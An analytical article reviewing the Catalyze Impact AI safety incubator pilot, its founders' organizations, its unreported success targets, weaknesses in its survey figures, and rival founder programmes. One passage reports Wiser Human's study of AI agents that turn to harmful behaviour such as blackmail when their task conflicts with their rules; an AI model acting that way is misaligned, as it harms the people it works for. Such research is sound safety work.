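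Mehta later qualified his praise for the programme. In his testimonial for Catalyze, he praised the mentoring, the contacts and the co-founder matching, and wrote, "I cannot imagine a scenario where Coordinal would exist without Catalyze." He was the only one of the four founders Catalyze quoted who gave the matching any credit. In the post-mortem, he still called the programme great for working out what building an organization would involve, but he thought he should have trusted his instincts about partners and perhaps gone solo from the start. He also wondered whether it would have been better to have no organization at all and to work with independent funding and much less administration. The two accounts are compatible, since Catalyze may well have been the reason Coordinal existed even if Mehta is no longer sure it should have been founded.

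More generally, he suspects that small grants can do harm when they keep a founder going without being enough for the work, and he thinks he needed at least 6 to 12 months free of fundraising. Joe, the LessWrong commenter, had a similar worry in 2023, whereas EA Funds wants more small first grants. They can both be right, since a grant large enough to test whether an idea is worth pursuing may be far too small to build a product with large computing bills. The difficulty for an incubator is that a founder who has just received a small first grant is already committed to an organization that will need the larger amount.

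### Wiser Human

Wiser Human received the least of the three and has had the least eventful history. Its founders, Francesca Gomez and Sebastien Ben M'Barek, had both worked in digital risk management. Wiser Human's *Expression of Interest* form dates its founding to the incubator in January 2025. Gomez thought she could not have got the mentors' feedback anywhere else, and said in her testimonial that by the end of the programme she and Ben M'Barek had a plan, some seed money and material for larger grant applications.

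The $15,000 that Catalyze reports was less than 4% of the $400,000 Wiser Human wanted, so the team started with something smaller. In their funding proposal, *Develop technical framework for human control mechanisms for agentic AI systems*, Gomez set out a first phase to identify the most likely ways for AI agents to cause harm. Their first finished project borrowed from the methods that companies use against untrustworthy employees. It tested whether safeguards could steer an AI system whose task conflicted with its rules away from harmful behaviour, such as blackmail, and towards raising the problem with someone.

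Wiser Human completed the project with a paper in October 2025, based on about 60,000 tests, and said it would continue with similar experiments. This is weaker evidence against Mehta's view of small grants than it seems, because all the project spending the founders reported was on computing, so they must have had savings or other income. They had also chosen a question that two people could answer in a few months, and a paper, unlike a research platform, does not need a company to maintain it.

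## What Catalyze reported, and what it changed afterwards

In its 2023 proposal on Manifund, Catalyze Impact set six indicators of success for the pilot. Its final report, posted there in 2025, gave survey figures, sums raised and testimonials, but did not return to the indicators. Manifund donors had paid for little of the pilot, so they could hardly expect a full evaluation. But Catalyze has not published one elsewhere, and outsiders can check very little.

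| Target set in 2023 | Public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 suitable researchers and 8 suitable entrepreneurs take part | Sixteen founders on the March 2025 list, not sorted by type | Not reported |
| At least 30% of the organizations each raise over $1 million within a year | $15,000 to $190,000 for each of three organizations | Not reported, very probably missed |
| Good research within two years, such as four papers at leading machine-learning conferences | One paper from Wiser Human in October 2025 | Not reported; the two years end in early 2027 |
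| More than 80% of graduates would recommend the programme | None | Not reported |
| At least three in five participants find a co-founder and still work with them four months later | Nine to eleven of the sixteen listed founders had a partner | Not reported, close either way |
| Participants meet an average of at least 20 people they could ask for a favour | Praise for the network in testimonials, but no count | Not reported |

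Thirty per cent of eleven organizations meant that four would have had to raise over $1 million within the year. In March 2025 only TamperSec was asking for that much. Netholabs had not named a sum, and none of the others had asked for more than about $700,000. Even if TamperSec and Netholabs had both raised over $1 million, two more organizations would have had to do the same. Under the plan in Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Seed Funding Network*, donors would give a team at most about $300,000, so each of the four would have needed a second, much larger round from other funders.

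The research target made sense for the cohort Catalyze had planned, which consisted entirely of technical research organizations. It suits the actual cohort less well because More Light could achieve its goals for whistleblowers, and TamperSec its goals for hardware, without submitting a paper to a conference.

Catalyze's co-founder target counted only partners who had met through the programme, so it was stricter than the count in the table. Coordinal Research told donors that its team had formed there. The March 2025 list does not show how many of the other pairs met that way.

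Catalyze also muddled its target of having more than 80% of graduates recommend the programme, by treating it as the same thing as an average Net Promoter Score above 8. People rate from 0 to 10 how likely they are to recommend something, and the Net Promoter Score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or lower. It is therefore not an average, and can range from −100 to +100.

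If eight out of ten graduates answer 10 and the other two answer 1, the average is 8.2 and the Net Promoter Score is +60. If all ten answer 8, the average is almost the same but the Net Promoter Score is zero, even though they would all probably recommend the programme. A target of above 8 is fairly demanding for an average rating but easy for a Net Promoter Score. Catalyze has not published either figure.

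### The survey results

The figures Catalyze did publish are favourable. More than 200 people applied, so if it admitted the 20 participants it had planned for, it accepted fewer than one in ten. Participants estimated that the programme had sped up their progress as founders by about 11 months on average. A typical founder therefore believed that three months in the programme had got them as far as 14 months would have without it.

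Catalyze has described this estimate in two ways. In its final report, it wrote that participants estimated an acceleration of about 11 months in total. In a September 2025 hiring announcement, it wrote that the programme had either enabled participants to found their organization or accelerated their progress by an average of 11 months. The difference matters because participants who would never have founded an organization without the programme can't estimate an acceleration in months. Catalyze did not say how many participants were in this group, or whether it left them out of the average.

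A few large answers can also raise the average of a small group. If nine people say six months and one says 56, the average is 11 months.

The participants' estimates also did not all measure the same thing. TamperSec existed before the pilot, so its founder could only estimate how much faster it had grown. Cecilia Callas was on the March list with a fellowship for AI company staff but had funding for a communications project a few months later, and it is hard to estimate how many months a programme saves someone who then changes projects.

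The value of an acceleration depends on the project. Jade Leung of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project thought her advice had brought conversations forward, and eleven months is a much larger effect than that. If dangerous AI may arrive within a few years, safety work done a year earlier could be much more useful. But Luthien and Coordinal both worked on tools that AI companies later built themselves, and a head start on such tools is valuable only until the companies catch up.

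Catalyze also asked participants how valuable their time in the programme was compared with what they would otherwise have done. The top two answers were "3-10x" and "10x+" as valuable, and 66% of participants chose one of them at the end of Phase 1 and 85% at the end of Phase 2. Catalyze did not publish the other answers, so we don't know whether the remaining participants found the programme more or less valuable than the alternative.

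The question was sensible because Catalyze's proposal had rated it moderately likely that the programme would take up the time of talented people who could have spent it better elsewhere. But participants had to compare the programme they had just experienced with an alternative they could only imagine, and they answered before they knew whether their organizations would work. Ronak Mehta praised the programme highly in his testimonial. In his May 2026 post-mortem for Coordinal Research, he estimated that the three jobs he had been doing for free would have cost close to $1 million a year at industry rates, so he might now answer the question differently.

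Catalyze did not say how many people answered. A share that rounds to 66% requires at least 29 respondents, so either Catalyze surveyed a much larger group than the 20 it had first planned for or, more likely, two thirds of the participants gave one of the top answers and Catalyze dropped the decimals. If it also dropped the decimals from the 85%, and no more than 21 people responded, there must have been 7, 14, 20 or 21 respondents. This is guesswork, but it suggests that one person's answer could move the result by several points.

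The rise from 66% to 85% looks like evidence that the London phase was better. It could also come entirely from people leaving. Here is a made-up example:

- At the end of Phase 1, 18 people answer, and 12 of them choose one of the top two options. That is 67%.
- Four of the six less satisfied people leave.
- At the end of Phase 2, the remaining 14 people give the same answers as before. Twelve out of 14 is 86%.

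Nobody in this example has changed their mind. Something similar could plausibly have happened in the pilot because participants were selected before London, and those who had not found a partner were presumably less satisfied and less likely to go. London may also really have been more valuable, because participants met mentors and donors there and worked in the same room. Catalyze could settle this by publishing the Phase 1 answers of only the people who went on to Phase 2.

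Participants may also have had reasons to be polite in the surveys. At the end of Phase 1 they were waiting to hear whether they could continue, and at the end of Phase 2 many hoped to get funding through Catalyze's network. Catalyze did not say whether the surveys were anonymous.

The more basic problem is the lack of a comparison group. People who apply to an incubator are unusually keen to found an organization, and some would have done so without help. The obvious comparison is with applicants who narrowly missed a place, but Catalyze has not published how many of them started organizations in 2025.

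Catalyze had rated it moderately likely that donors' money would have done more good in other field-building projects or existing safety organizations. Even a perfect survey of participants could not test this, because the answer depends on what the pilot cost, which Catalyze has not published, and what the same sum would have achieved elsewhere.

### What Catalyze seems to have learned

Catalyze does not appear to have published a review of what went wrong in the pilot and what should change. As of June 2026, Bos had posted on the Effective Altruism Forum about the funding network, the eleven organizations and the hiring round, but had not posted such a review. Other incubators have been more open. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's founders wrote a detailed retrospective, and BlueDot Impact's *A BlueDot incubator v1* came out a week after the five-day programme it describes and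 reports the organizers' difficulties in matching co-founders.

Catalyze's September 2025 hiring announcement comes closest to a statement of lessons, though Catalyze did not present it as one. In 2023 it had said the bottleneck was a shortage of AI safety jobs. In the announcement, it wrote that funding existed and that the bottleneck was a lack of talented founders. It also wanted its next programme lead to measure participants' satisfaction, the money they raised and the impact of their organizations, and to improve the programme's design each time. These measures would cover much more than the pilot's final report did.

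Other lessons have to be inferred from what Catalyze did next, and there may be other explanations for each.

Catalyze probably concluded that finding good founders was harder than getting applications. More than 200 people had applied to the pilot, yet Catalyze wanted one of the two people it planned to hire to work full-time on recruitment and selection, including headhunting. This fits Ryan Kidd's early worry that there might not be enough high-level research talent. But an organization that plans to run several programmes a year needs a recruiter anyway.

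Catalyze also seems to have decided that founders needed more help choosing what to build. It had relied on the pilot's participants to bring their own plans, but in 2025 it described its job as helping founders choose a highly impactful direction and find partners, mentors and money. Bos has since mentioned a Catalyze list of "AI Safety & Resilience Founding Opportunities". From 2026, Catalyze intended each programme to address a particular gap in the field.

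This brings Catalyze closer to Charity Entrepreneurship's practice of choosing ideas before founders. It might also partly answer Joe's objection that an incubator would encourage whatever was easiest to start, because Catalyze can steer people towards neglected work if it chooses the gap. But Joe was most concerned about ideas that are hard to explain to anyone, and those are unlikely to make it onto a list.

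The clearest change was in location. Catalyze strongly preferred to hire people in the San Francisco Bay Area and planned to open a US office by the end of 2025. Most of the pilot's teams were on the American west coast or expected to move there, which would be a good reason for the change, though Catalyze didn't give it as one.

### Did a second cohort run?

In the September announcement, Catalyze Impact said it planned to run multiple programmes a year from 2026. The two new staff would start around early November 2025, as its second or third hires, on salaries of roughly $75,000 to $150,000 each. Together they would cost $150,000 to $300,000 a year, more than the roughly $130,000 Catalyze had raised for the whole pilot by mid-2024, so it must have had, or expected, much more money than before.

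By spring 2026, Catalyze was offering founders individual support and reporting a total of about 15 organizations on its website. The pilot, by contrast, had a single application deadline and promised participants a community of fellow founders.

There is no public sign that a second cohort had run by then. Bos's forum posts up to June 2026 do not include a call for one, but this is weak evidence, since they do not include the call for the pilot either, and Catalyze may recruit through other channels. The number of organizations is stronger evidence. The pilot accounts for eleven of the 15, which leaves about four, and a second cohort of similar size would have brought the total to more than 20. Catalyze could have run a small programme by invitation, but it seems more likely that it helped four teams one at a time, since its website offered that kind of help.

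With individual support, Catalyze no longer has to find 20 good people who can all start on the same day, and founders who already have a partner, or don't want one, can skip the matching. After his own co-founder splits, Mehta suspects that people tell founders to get a co-founder partly because it makes funders feel safer. But someone who does need a partner will not meet 15 or 20 candidates through individual advice. Mehta and Callas also both valued being among other founders, which an adviser can't easily replace.

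Catalyze has continued to look for founders in public, and at some point it held online question-and-answer sessions with people who had started organizations. According to Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Jacob Lagerros*, 159 people attended a session with the founder of Ulyssean, a company that develops security for AI data centres. Catalyze Impact's *Q&A with Jaime Sevilla on founding Epoch AI* reports that 165 attended a session about Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. A similar session before the pilot had drawn about 40. Catalyze clearly has enough people interested in founding, though attending a video call takes much less commitment than quitting a job.

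### Three other ways to help founders

The pilot tried to help people find a partner, work out a plan and start building, all between November and February. By late 2026, other groups were running programmes that focused on one of these steps.

The newest is a two-week sprint in San Francisco for people looking for a co-founder, which began on 3 December 2026. The organizers decided to launch it about a week earlier, when they heard they had funding. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) reports that the team advertised everywhere it could and got five sign-ups in two days, three of them spam. Emails to selected people worked much better and brought in the most capable candidates. The organizers took 30 participants and turned away some strong applicants. The success of the emails gives some support to Catalyze's interest in headhunting.

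Sprint participants have more possible partners than they would have had in even the largest version of Catalyze's pilot, and they meet in person from the start. But they have only two weeks to test a partnership, while Catalyze's participants had most of two months. The sprint has no results yet. Its web page belongs to AI Safety Founders, a community that had earlier held a matching event in San Francisco for 50 people, grouped by the problem they were working on.

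After its own trouble matching co-founders, BlueDot Impact now leaves more of the search to applicants. Its *Incubator Week* page suggests that they send a possible co-founder a link to the programme, and offers a database for those who need to look further. Applicants do not need an idea, because BlueDot will help them find one.

GovAI, which researches how to govern advanced AI, focuses on working out what to build. It gives a prospective founder a salaried post for a year, typically paying £70,000 to £113,500 in London, and partner funders provide about $150,000 in seed funding (*Entrepreneur-in-Residence*, 2026). GovAI also offers regular advice, introductions to possible co-founders and help finding a fiscal sponsor, and takes no share of the new organization. Its suggested projects include a group that would use public data and AI to investigate treaty violations, and another that would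 place security engineers in hospitals and water systems.

GovAI's entrepreneurs hardly need to raise any money for a year, which is close to what Mehta thought he had needed. GovAI also accepts a deliberate decision not to launch as a good outcome, whereas an incubator that measures itself by the number of organizations it creates has less reason to tell someone to stop. But GovAI's approach is more expensive. A salary plus seed funding comes to at least $230,000 per founder, compared with nearly $32,000 per participant in Catalyze's original budget.

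Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley that houses more than 25 AI safety organizations, helps founders who have already settled on a plan. Its residency will run from 11 January to 2 July 2027 for three to six teams. Teams get desks, a staff adviser, help with hiring and introductions to funders, but no curriculum or direct funding. They must be in the building at least three days a week. Constellation considers solo founders on the same terms as teams, though it expects most people to arrive with a partner and some money.

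Constellation believes that people exploring ideas already have plenty of support, and that the difficult stage comes later, when founders have a plan and perhaps some early funding but few staff or contacts. It can introduce founders to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more, near the top of the range Catalyze had in mind for its seed network. In mid-2025, Luthien was roughly at the stage Constellation describes, with a year's funding, a prototype in development and a single founder from the pilot.
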